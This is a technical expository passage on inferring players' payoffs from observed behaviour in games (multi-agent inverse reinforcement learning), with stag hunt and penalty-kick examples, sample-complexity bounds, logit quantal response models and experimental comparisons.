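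| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 hunts hares** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

In the second, the hunters have a strong reason not to hunt hares together:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 hunts hares** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Under the first table, hunting stag together is the only equilibrium. Under the second, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 2 either way, so one hunting stag while the other hunts hares is also an equilibrium. Hunting hares together is an equilibrium in the original stag hunt but not under either of these tables. If player 2 switched to hares, player 1 would switch too under the original payoffs but would keep hunting stag under either table.

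The second table fits only because of ties. If each hunter strictly preferred stag when the other hunted stag, a lone hare hunter would always want to switch, so the uneven equilibria would disappear. But even after excluding ties, the observer can't tell whether hunting hares together is an equilibrium. It is one under the original payoffs but not under the first table, and both fit without ties.

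A wrong reward does less harm with a single actor, whose optimal policies all have the same value. If the observed policy is strictly better than every other policy under the inferred reward, anyone who maximizes that reward will behave as the actor did, even if the reward is wrong. This is not true in a game. Suppose the first table is correct and the observer infers the original stag hunt payoffs. Someone who computes an equilibrium from those payoffs may find the one in which both hunt hares. Under the true payoffs, each hunter would get −1 and could get 0 by switching to stag, so the Nash gap is 1. In the final version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi build a game in which the players' first joint choice sends them to a state they never leave. An error in that choice lowers their payoffs at every later step, and the Nash gap can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if $\gamma=0.99$.

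The conditions constrain the payoffs so little because they hold the other player's strategy fixed. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues reduce inference in a game to one single-actor problem for each player. Freihaut and Ramponi credit them with noticing the limits of learning from a single equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter definition of the feasible set, which keeps only the payoffs that rationalize every equilibrium of the true game. In the original stag hunt, this would narrow the set considerably. Seeing both hunters hunt hares would show that hare is at least as good as stag against a hare hunter. Seeing the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag two thirds of the time, would show that hare's advantage against a hare hunter is twice stag's advantage against a stag hunter.

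But an observer rarely sees all the equilibria of a game, and computing even one is intractable in general. The stricter definition also allows payoffs that add new equilibria. If the first table is correct, the observer has already seen the game's only equilibrium and still can't rule out the original stag hunt payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi also suggest looking for payoffs that make the observed equilibrium the only one. This would work for the first table, but would exclude the true payoffs if the hunters were playing the original game, which has three equilibria.

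### Partners or opponents

Freihaut and Ramponi warn that a single equilibrium can correspond to many reward structures, "potentially changing the game's nature". Their example is a coordination game that becomes one in which the players do better by choosing differently. It can also be unclear whether the players are working together at all.

Two hunters who both hunt stag may be maximizing a common payoff, their total catch. They could instead be playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a hunter who goes after the stag alone gains 1 and the other loses 1, while both get 0 if they hunt the same animal. Either hunter would then lose 1 by switching to hares while the other hunted stag, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium of this zero-sum game.

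Mixed play can be just as ambiguous. If both players use all their actions, the observations fit equally well when all of one player's payoffs change sign, as in the earlier example with two rows and two columns. This change turns a zero-sum game into a game with a common payoff, and the same strategies remain an equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, two people who choose each action a third of the time may be trying to beat each other, or they may both want player 1 to win. Watching more rounds would not help an observer tell which is true.

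### Pure equilibria over many states

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi give a formula for the feasible rewards of a Markov game when the players follow a pure Nash equilibrium, which assigns each player a single action in every state. Let $a_*^{-i}$ be the equilibrium actions of everyone except player $i$ in state $s$. A reward function fits if, for every player $i$, there are numbers $V^i(s)$ and $A^i(s,a^i)\ge0$ such that

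$$R^i(s,a^i,a_*^{-i})=V^i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^i,a_*^{-i})\,V^i(s')-A^i(s,a^i)$$

for every state and every action $a^i$ of that player, with $A^i=0$ for the player's own equilibrium action. $V^i(s)$ is the value of the state to the player, and $A^i$ is what the player would lose by taking a different action once and then returning to the equilibrium. In the original stag hunt, which has a single round, $V^1$ is 4 and $A^1$ for Hare is 1.

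Rewards for joint actions in which another player departs from the equilibrium do not appear in the formula, so they can take any value. (The formula printed in the paper omits the condition $A^i\ge0$ and fixes these other rewards too, which contradicts the stag hunt example.) If each player has ten actions, the formula covers 10 of a player's 100 rewards in each state with two players, and 10 of 1,000 with three.

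To use the formula, the observer has to know the transition probabilities and the players' strategies. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the observer can estimate them with a generative model, a simulator that shows where any joint action leads from any state, and that the observer tries every combination equally often. The goal is to estimate the set well enough that every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set, and the reverse. For each such pair, any equilibrium computed from the estimated reward must have a Nash gap of at most $\epsilon$ under the true one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most

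$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S|\prod_i|\mathcal A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $\prod_i|\mathcal A^i|$ the number of joint actions.

With ten states, two players with five actions each, rewards of up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 200 million samples. A third player with five actions would multiply this by five, and raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 would multiply it by about 12,000. Most of the samples are used to learn how the world responds to the players. In a game with one round, $\gamma$ is 0 and so is the bound, because a single observation of a pure equilibrium shows the players' complete strategies. The observer of the two stag hunters therefore knows the feasible set exactly from the first day, and that set contains all the games described above.

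### Estimating the set when players mix

If the players randomise between actions, the observer also has to estimate how often they choose each one. Barbara and colleagues study two players with $n$ actions each who repeat a one-round game without changing their strategies. They state their results for losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. Each payoff lies between −1 and 1.

The Hausdorff distance measures how much the estimated set of payoff tables differs from the true set. It is the largest distance from any table in either set to the closest table in the other, where the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry. For example, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3 are at distance 2, because the nearest point to 3 in the shorter interval is 1. Measuring only from the true set to the estimated set would give a perfect score to an observer who reported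 that every payoff table fits.

Barbara and colleagues use an example with two actions to show that a tiny change in behaviour can make this distance jump. In terms of the hunters, suppose player 2 always hunts stag. If player 1 always does so too, the feasible set contains all payoffs for which stag is at least as good as hare, including 1 for stag and −1 for hare. If player 1 instead hunts hare with probability $\pi$, however small, the two payoffs must be equal. The equal payoffs nearest to 1 and −1 are 0 and 0, so the distance between the two sets is 1, which is half the range of a payoff.

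An observer who has seen only stag hunting can't tell these cases apart. The probability of seeing no hare hunting in $m$ days is $(1-\pi)^m$. This falls below 5% after about 3,000 days if $\pi$ is one in a thousand, and after about 3 million if $\pi$ is one in a million. The observer doesn't know how small $\pi$ might be, so if the hunter really does hunt stag every day, no number of days is enough to establish it. Barbara and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method can reliably estimate the feasible set in every game if the players are in an exact equilibrium.

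The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that the players choose every action they use with at least some probability $\pi_{\min}$. The method is simple. The observer counts how often each player takes each action, and reports all payoffs for which these frequencies would be an equilibrium. To have an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the observer needs about

$$\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

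rounds. The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action that the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate the frequencies. Barbara and colleagues prove that no other method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

With ten actions, a 5% risk of failure, a probability of 1% for the rarest action and an error of 0.1, the two terms are about 530 and 1,300. The constants could change these numbers considerably, but the formula shows how they grow. Halving the error would raise the second term to about 5,200, and lowering the rarest action's probability to 0.1% would raise the first to about 5,300.

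Once the observer has seen which actions the players use, small errors in the frequencies do little harm. In the mixed equilibrium of the original stag hunt, player 2 hunts stag two thirds of the time. Suppose the observer counts 70% instead. At that frequency, the original payoffs would give player 1 an average of 2.8 for stag and 2.7 for hare, so they no longer fit exactly. Lowering player 1's two payoffs for stag by 0.1 makes them fit again, so the estimated set contains payoffs very close to the true ones. The general proof adjusts payoffs in the same way.

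### Allowing a small regret

The jump occurs because an exact equilibrium allows no mistakes. A hunter who goes after hares once in a thousand days must be indifferent between hares and the usual choice, although a lapse might be the more natural explanation. Barbara and colleagues also study approximate equilibria, in which each player may have a regret of up to $\alpha$.

If stag is better than hare by $g$, a hunter who hunts hares with probability $\pi$ has a regret of $\pi g$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\pi=0.001$, $g$ could be as large as 10. But payoffs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the occasional hare puts no limit on how much better stag can be, and the jump disappears. The observer no longer needs to assume a smallest probability. For small errors, the required number of rounds is of order

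$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\alpha}.$$

Again, no method can do better than this. With ten actions, a 5% risk, an error of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 130,000 rounds, and halving the tolerance would double that.

The observer needs so many rounds because some rare actions still matter. With a tolerance of 0.01, a hunter who hunts hares 0.5% of the time could prefer stag by the full 2 points. At 0.65%, the preference can be at most about 1.54. Telling these two frequencies apart takes a lot of data, and a smaller tolerance moves the problem to even rarer actions. A cruder analysis would give $\alpha^2$ in place of $\alpha$, or 13 million rounds in the example. Barbara and colleagues improve on this by noting that players with little regret can only rarely take actions that greatly reduce their payoff. The observer's count of rare actions also varies less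 from sample to sample than a count of common ones.

The observer has to choose the tolerance. A larger tolerance makes estimation easier, partly because there is less to learn. With a tolerance of 2, for example, every payoff table fits every kind of play, so the observer needs no data. An observer who believes that the players are in an exact equilibrium can also report the set for a small tolerance, since that set still contains the true payoffs.

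### How useful a large set is

These results concern how accurately the observer can locate the set, which may still be very large. Two players with ten actions each have 200 payoffs between them. If they use all their actions, equilibrium gives nine equations for each player. That leaves 182 dimensions in which the payoffs can vary, even if the observer knows exactly how often each action is played.

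An observer can still answer some questions with a large set. If somebody offered both hunters a bonus for hunting stag, hunting stag together would remain an equilibrium under every payoff in the set, so the observer can predict this with confidence. But if player 2 turned to hares, player 1 would switch under some payoffs and not under others. Reporting both possibilities is more honest than choosing one, though the observer could have listed them without watching the hunters. A user who has to act could prepare for the worst case, but when the set allows almost anything, the worst case may be too implausible to take seriously. Bergerault and colleagues contrast Hausdorff guarantees, which only ensure that the set contains a good approximation to each plausible reward, with their own aim of finding a single reward that leads to good decisions.

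The set contains no more information than the frequencies the observer calculated it from, and it may be less convenient to pass on. A user who later learns that the game is zero-sum might want to keep only the zero-sum payoffs from an estimated set. Barbara and colleagues warn that this can fail, because an estimated set close to the true one may still contain no exactly zero-sum games. Keeping all the nearly zero-sum games may leave too many. With the frequencies, the user could calculate the set of zero-sum payoffs directly, which takes about as many rounds of data as the general problem. Users who postpone their choice of assumptions, as Barbara and colleagues recommend, should therefore keep the data.

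A set of feasible payoffs can also exclude the true ones, even though reporting a set seems cautious. In Goeree and Holt's 320-cent game, people did not play an exact equilibrium, so the set that assumes exact equilibrium excludes the true payoffs. A tolerance of about 6 cents would include them, along with many others.

Extra assumptions shrink the set, but some help much less than others. Symmetry means the players' payoffs are the same when they swap roles. It reduces the stag hunt from eight unknown payoffs to four, but it also makes the two comparisons identical. Both of Freihaut and Ramponi's tables are symmetric, so the assumption excludes neither.

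Assuming the game is zero-sum narrows the set more. With ten actions each, it reduces the 182 free directions to 82. With two actions each, it almost determines the payoffs. If both players in a zero-sum game choose their actions by tossing a fair coin, player 1 must get one payoff whenever the actions match and another whenever they differ. The observer still doesn't know which payoff is larger, so can't tell whether player 1 is trying to match player 2's action or avoid matching it.

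Freihaut and Ramponi identify rewards from noisy play by assuming that they are separable, meaning that a player's reward is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's. If the observer of the two stag hunters assumed this, they would conclude that stag is at least as good as hare whatever the other hunter does. That would answer the question about player 2 turning to hares, but the answer would be wrong for the original stag hunt, where the hunters' rewards aren't separable.

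Describing payoffs with a few parameters can help more. Bergerault and colleagues point out that any payoff table can be written as a weighted sum of features if every joint action is allowed its own feature, so the gain comes from using fewer features. Suppose the observer knows what each hunter catches in each case, and the catches are the payoffs in the original table. The only unknown is the effort of hunting stag, which costs each hunter $w$. If both hunt stag, then $4-w\ge3$, so $w$ is at most 1. If player 2 switched to hares, player 1 would get $-w$ from stag and 2 from hares, and so would switch too, whatever the effort. This prediction assumes that the hunters care only about food and effort. A hunter who took enough pride in hunting stag alone would not switch, and the observer can't rule this out because neither hunter has been seen hunting stag alone.

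## Noisy play and the unknown degree of rationality

Suppose a player chooses Up in 73% of rounds and Down in the rest. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium must conclude that the two actions are worth exactly the same to this player. It seems more natural to think that the player prefers Up and sometimes makes a mistake. Quantal response models assume this, and also assume that players make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

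In the usual version, the logit form, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{\eta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta U(a')}},$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected payoff from $a$, given how the others behave. The number $\eta$ is the player's precision. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and as $\eta$ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best one. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, all the players choose in this way, and each correctly allows for the others' mistakes.

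The formula has two common justifications. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, assume that players misjudge the cost of each action by a random amount and then take the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this gives exactly the logit formula. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, instead have each player maximize expected payoff plus $1/\eta$ times the entropy of their own strategy, which rewards players for spreading their choices. This approach, called entropy regularization, gives the same formula. An observer therefore can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether a player is misjudging the actions or varying them on purpose.

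### What a mistake reveals

The formula that An and Du used to compare payoffs comes from dividing the probability of one action by that of another, which makes the sums cancel:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(a')}=\frac{e^{\eta U(a)}}{e^{\eta U(a')}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p(a)}{p(a')}=\eta\,\big[U(a)-U(a')\big].$$

The log ratio of the two probabilities equals the precision times the difference in expected payoff. For the player who chooses Up 73% of the time, the log ratio is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. A payoff difference of 1 at precision 1 gives this value, and so does a difference of 0.5 at precision 2.

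Mistakes can make payoffs easier to infer, as they do in Stackelberg games, because how often a player makes them depends on how much better one action is than the other. A perfect player would choose Up every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 100. At precision 1, a noisy player chooses Up 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1, 73% if it is better by 1, and 95% if it is better by 3.

However, the observer has to see mistakes to estimate how much better one action is than another. At precision 10, a player for whom Up is better by 1 chooses Down about once in 22,000 rounds. Someone who watched for 1,000 rounds would probably never see the player choose Down, and could conclude only that the difference is large.

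### When the equations determine the payoffs

A player with $m$ actions provides $m-1$ log ratios, and so $m-1$ equations. An exact equilibrium in which the player uses every action provides the same number of equations, but with zeros on the right-hand side. All-zero payoffs and payoffs with the sign reversed therefore fit exact mixed play but not noisy play, unless every action is equally common. In a zero-sum game with ten actions per player, both kinds of play give 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs, which leaves 82 free directions.

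Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that player 1's payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $Q(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^{\top}\theta$, and that player 2 receives $-Q(a,b)$. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two players' strategies, and we compare every action with the player's first one, the equations are

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,\big[\phi(a,b)-\phi(1,b)\big]^{\top}\theta=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

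$$\sum_a\mu(a)\,\big[\phi(a,b)-\phi(a,1)\big]^{\top}\theta=-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

When the two players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m+n-2$ equations, all linear in $\theta$. They determine $\theta$ if and only if $d$ of them are linearly independent, where $d$ is the number of features. This rank condition requires at least $d$ equations, but having that many may not be enough.

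Take a penalty kick in football. The kicker gains $\theta_1$ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and $\theta_2$ for shooting towards the kicker's stronger side, and the goalkeeper loses whatever the kicker gains. Suppose the kicker shoots to the stronger side 60% of the time, the goalkeeper dives that way 70% of the time, and both have a precision of 1. The goalkeeper's choices give the first equation and the kicker's give the second:

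$$0.2\,\theta_1=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3},\qquad -0.4\,\theta_1+\theta_2=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}.$$

The solution is $\theta_1\approx4.2$ and $\theta_2\approx2.1$. If both players instead chose each side half the time, the equations would become $0\cdot\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=0$. The observer would learn that the kicker has no stronger side, but $\theta_1$ could have any value, because both players would choose evenly however high the stakes were. Nearly even play also makes the estimate of $\theta_1$ unreliable. If the kicker chose the stronger side 51% of the time, the observer would have to divide by 0.02 to find $\theta_1$, which would multiply any error in the goalkeeper's log ratio by 50.

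If each player has two actions, their play can determine at most two features. If the kicker also gained something extra from beating the goalkeeper on the stronger side, there would be three unknowns and two equations. If both players could also choose the middle of the goal, there would be two more equations.

### Estimating payoffs when the precision is known

The method of Liao and colleagues has two steps. The observer counts how often each player takes each action, puts the frequencies into the equations, and finds the $\theta$ that comes closest to satisfying them all, by least squares. The observer must know the features and the precision, which is the same for both players. If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared error in the estimated payoff table is at most of order

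$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

after $N$ rounds. The error itself shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

If the condition fails, the method reports every $\theta$ below a certain size that nearly satisfies the equations. This set approaches the true feasible set at the same rate. The abrupt jumps that Barbara and colleagues found with exact equilibria do not arise, because logit players take every action with some probability. Rare actions still make estimation harder. For noisy players in a Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples is their bound for pure equilibria divided by the fourth power of the smallest action probability. If that probability is 10%, the bound is 10,000 times larger.

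Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the equations from all the states together determine $Q$, which now includes the value of what follows. Subtracting the expected value of the next state from $Q$ gives the reward, so the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities. An error at one step carries over to earlier ones, and the reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and all later steps. The error again shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of observed games, if the players visit every state often enough. A second version pools information across states by assuming a formula for the strategies. It doesn't require regular visits to every state, but it guarantees only a small average error.

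All the experiments used simulated players who followed the model. In a game with two features, where the two players had four and six actions, the estimates approached the true payoffs at about the predicted rate. In another game with six features, where each player had six actions, the estimates did not approach the true payoffs at all. Ten equations should be enough for six unknowns, so some must have been redundant. The equilibrium computed from the wrong payoffs still approached the players' true behaviour.

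The results for a Markov game with four states and six steps were less clear. With ten times as much data, the error in predicted behaviour fell from 0.0071 to 0.0024, close to the 3.2-fold drop expected from the theory. The error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44, possibly because the program returned a candidate reward that was not necessarily the best fit. Liao and colleagues call the method sample-efficient, which these figures support better for behaviour than for rewards.

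### When the precision is unknown

An observer of real people doesn't know their precision and so, as with DIML, can't infer the scale of the payoffs from their choices. $\eta$ and $\theta$ appear in the equations only as a product, so a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the two together by assuming that the payoff vector has a known length $C$. They first solve the equations as if the precision were 1, which gives an estimate $\hat z$ of the product $\eta\theta$. Then

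$$\hat\eta=\frac{\lVert\hat z\rVert}{C},\qquad\hat\theta=\frac{\hat z}{\hat\eta}.$$

The first step uses all the data, and the second only rescales the result to the assumed length. The assumption alone therefore separates payoffs from precision. If the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often, there is exactly one solution of each length. The errors in both estimates shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

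In simulations with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 rounds, Virk and colleagues' method, which estimates the precision, had an average error in $\theta$ of 0.12. A method given the true precision had an error of 0.14. Its error rose to 0.50 when it was given twice the true precision, and to 1.04 when it was given half. Virk and colleagues present this as evidence that the precision has to be estimated. But the true payoff vector had length 1, and their method was given this length. Halving or doubling a vector of length 1 produces errors of 0.5 and 1 by itself, so the comparison is mostly between a correct assumption about length and a wrong assumption about precision. In another test, they gave their method a length that was up to ten times too large or too small. The estimated precision was then wrong by a corresponding factor, but the direction of $\theta$ remained accurate.

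The direction of the payoff vector shows how much one feature matters relative to another, for example that the kicker cares twice as much about fooling the goalkeeper as about using the stronger side. Comparing people also requires the vector's length. Suppose one person chooses Up 73% of the time and another 88%. The second person's log odds are twice as large, so they may care twice as much about the difference, or they may choose twice as precisely. An observer who gives both people's payoff vectors the same length assumes that they care equally overall and attributes any difference in overall strength to precision, so the result isn't evidence of who has more at stake.

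If one feature is an amount of money, the observer can express the value of the other features in money, whatever the precision. The observer can then compare what two people would pay, but not how much a given sum matters to each of them.

### Noise and the number of equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi use noisy play for a different reason. They propose entropy regularization because it leaves only one equilibrium, which avoids the ambiguity that arises when a game has several. In their example, two hunters each get 3 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting hares together, and 0 otherwise. The first hunter has a precision of 0.5 and the second of 1, and they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. An observer who knows the precisions, and knows that the game is symmetric, can solve two equations to find that stag is better by 3 against a stag hunter and hare is better by 1 against a hare hunter.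 This excludes both of the misleading payoff tables that fit two hunters who always hunt stag. The observer still can't find the four payoffs from these two differences.

The example works partly because the hunters have different precisions. If they had the same precision and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical, and the observer could not find both differences.

Noisy play can also have several equilibria. In the original stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, two hunters with a precision of 1 have only one quantal response equilibrium, in which each hunts stag about 20% of the time. At a precision of 5 there are three, in which each hunts stag almost never, about 73% of the time, or about 99% of the time. As the players become more precise, these equilibria approach those of the original game.

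Yu and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium at any level of noise. In ordinary two-player games, the parts of the players' costs that depend on each other's actions must cancel out, as they do in a zero-sum game. The stag hunt doesn't meet this condition. Yu and colleagues use the condition to design incentives, such as tolls that keep two vehicles from choosing the same path. They do not estimate the players' existing costs.

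The log-ratio equations hold in each equilibrium, even when there are several. Having several equilibria matters when the observer wants to predict what the players will do after a change. It also matters if the data mix equilibria, because average frequencies are then misleading, as they were for the hunters who followed the weather.

### How well the logit form fits people

The payoffs inferred from choice frequencies depend on the exact form assumed for the noise. Suppose a player chooses the better action 73% of the time in one decision and 99.9% in another. The second payoff difference is 6.9 times the first under the logit form, but 5.0 times if the errors are normally distributed. Some errors may have nothing to do with payoffs. A player who chooses Up 73% of the time because it comes first on the screen will appear to value it more, and further observation will only make the observer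 more confident of this. Changing the order of the options would reveal the bias.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of logit choice in games, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions each, and gave participants no feedback between games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model with logit noise and risk aversion, in which players expect their opponents to choose at random, scored 82%.

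The score rose to 96% when the model had players think one step further ahead and let their precision, and their beliefs about the other player's precision, vary from game to game. People were less precise in more complex games, such as those requiring more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their choices when games were more complex, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some language models also depart further from canonical play as games become more complex, to about the same degree as people. People who find a game confusing choose as if its outcome mattered less to them, so an observer who assumes constant precision will mistake complexity for low stakes.

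These results support logit noise more than quantal response equilibrium, since the successful models let players be wrong about one another. The results also describe groups, not individuals, because each game had only about 39 decisions, all by different people. If 73% of people firmly preferred Up and the rest firmly preferred Down, nobody would be making mistakes, but the group's choices would look like those of a single noisy player.

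Goeree and Holt's 320-cent game shows how players' wrong beliefs can distort the payoffs an observer infers. Given how the column players behaved, top earned the row players about 11 cents more than bottom on average, and 96% chose it, which implies a precision of about 0.28, with payoffs in cents. Right earned the column players about 37 cents more than left, but only 84% chose it, which implies a precision of 0.045. An observer who assumed that the column players were as precise as the row players would infer that right was better by only 6 cents. The row players may have expected more column players to go left. If they expected half to do so, top would have looked better by 120 cents, and their precision would have been only 0.026.

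Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared inferred payoffs with the true ones, using data from 108 laboratory sessions in which people played one of 12 games for 200 rounds. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the other seven and how often the players chose each action. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. The table gives the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily, and how often an estimate came within 3 of the true payoff.

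| Assumption about the players | Error | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 83% |
| Best response to a sample of the other player's past actions | 2.39 | 85% |
| Lower regret is more likely (averaging method) | 2.32 | 81% |

Allowing for noise clearly improved on Nash equilibrium. The averaging method in the last row, from *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, does not assume equilibrium. Its advantage over quantal response equilibrium was not statistically significant. The model in the third row assumes that players choose perfectly given what they have seen, so their mistakes come from limited experience. It did at least as well as the logit model, which suggests that people's errors are not only random slips.

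The test was also favourable to the logit model, because Noti used a precision of 1.05, the value that best fitted these same experiments when all the payoffs were known. Even so, the method made some large errors, possibly because it finds a hidden payoff by dividing by the probability that the other player takes the corresponding action. If the other player goes left only 10% of the time, an error of 0.5 in the difference between the row player's expected payoffs becomes an error of 5 in the hidden payoff.

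## Inferring rewards in games played over many states

In a game played over many states, a good action may bring no immediate reward. A footballer scores no points by running towards the goal with the ball. An observer has to work out whether the player wants to score, wants to keep the ball from the other side, or just likes being at that end of the pitch.

Players in such a game compare actions by their long-run value. If everyone follows the observed policies after the next move, the value to player $i$ of joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ is

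$$Q^i(s,\mathbf a)=R^i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V^i(s').$$

Behaviour is evidence about $Q^i$, which mixes the immediate reward with everything that follows, so different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The player now gets a bonus for entering a state with a high number and pays it back on leaving. Over the whole game, the additions come to

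$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

because all the other terms cancel. No policy can change the starting state, so the players have no reason to behave differently. A footballer who earns extra points for approaching the goal, and loses them again for retreating, can play exactly like one who earns points only for goals. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game as they were.

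The other players' policies are also part of each player's surroundings. If player 2 follows policy $\pi^2$, player 1's action $a^1$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2).$$

A run down the left wing therefore leads to different states once the defender starts to cover the left.

### Methods that need complete policies

In 2013, Beling, Cogill and Lin proposed a method for zero-sum Markov games with two players. The observer knows both players' policies in every state, and how each joint action changes the state. Let $Q$ and $V$ be the values to player 1. The policies are in equilibrium if

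$$\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,Q(s,a^1,a^2)\le V(s)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{a^1}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,Q(s,a^1,a^2)\ge V(s)$$

for every state and every action. As in games with one round, the conditions are linear in the unknown rewards.

To choose among the rewards that fit, the observer starts with a Gaussian prior. Its mean $\mu$ is a guess at every reward, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records which rewards are likely to be similar. The most probable reward vector $r$ is the one that minimizes

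$$\tfrac12(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

among those that satisfy the equilibrium conditions. The method therefore changes the prior guess only as much as the behaviour requires. If the guess already fits, the method returns it unchanged, so an observer who guessed zero everywhere would get zero everywhere.

*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tested this method against a single-actor one. Two players move around a pitch of 20 squares, and each scores by carrying the ball into one of two goal squares. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 800 states. The single-actor method uses the same kind of prior but treats player B's policy as part of player A's environment. The prior guess gave A 0.8 points for having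 the ball and −0.8 for not having it. The rewards inferred by the game method were closer to the true ones.

In a harder version, the player with the ball could also shoot, with a chance of success that depended on the square. Lin and colleagues then had two simulated players use the inferred rewards. A took its rewards from the single-actor method and B from the game method, and each worked out its best policy as if its own rewards were correct. If both had used the true rewards, they would have been evenly matched. With a medium-strength prior guess about the goals, B won 63% of the rounds that had a winner. It won 77% when the ball never changed hands and 62% when it always did. With either a weaker or a stronger guess, B won every round that had a winner. Oddly, the single-actor rewards did worse with better prior knowledge, which Lin and colleagues don't explain. Because the results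 leave out rounds that nobody won, a score of 100% could come from few rounds.

This experiment measured how well each method recovered a known reward and how well its results transferred to changed rules. The game method had an advantage because it was given the fact that the game was zero-sum, so it could use B's behaviour as evidence about A's rewards. The single-actor method used only A's behaviour. In the version with shooting, it also estimated A's average reward against B's old policy, and that estimate may be wrong once B plays differently.

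*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) extended the approach to games that are not zero-sum. It covers five standards of good play, and the observer must know which one the players follow. The players may together maximize their total reward, or they may play the Nash equilibrium or the correlated equilibrium with the highest total. They may also play a coordination equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the highest payoff they could get from any joint action, or an adversarial equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player would be hurt if the other changed action.

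The type of equilibrium an observer assumes can reverse the conclusion about payoffs. If two hunters both hunt stag, an observer who assumes a coordination equilibrium concludes that player 1 is at least as well off hunting stag with a partner as alone, while one who assumes an adversarial equilibrium concludes that player 1 is at least as well off alone. The behaviour supports neither conclusion. In the original stag hunt, the adversarial assumption gives the wrong answer, because a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of 4.

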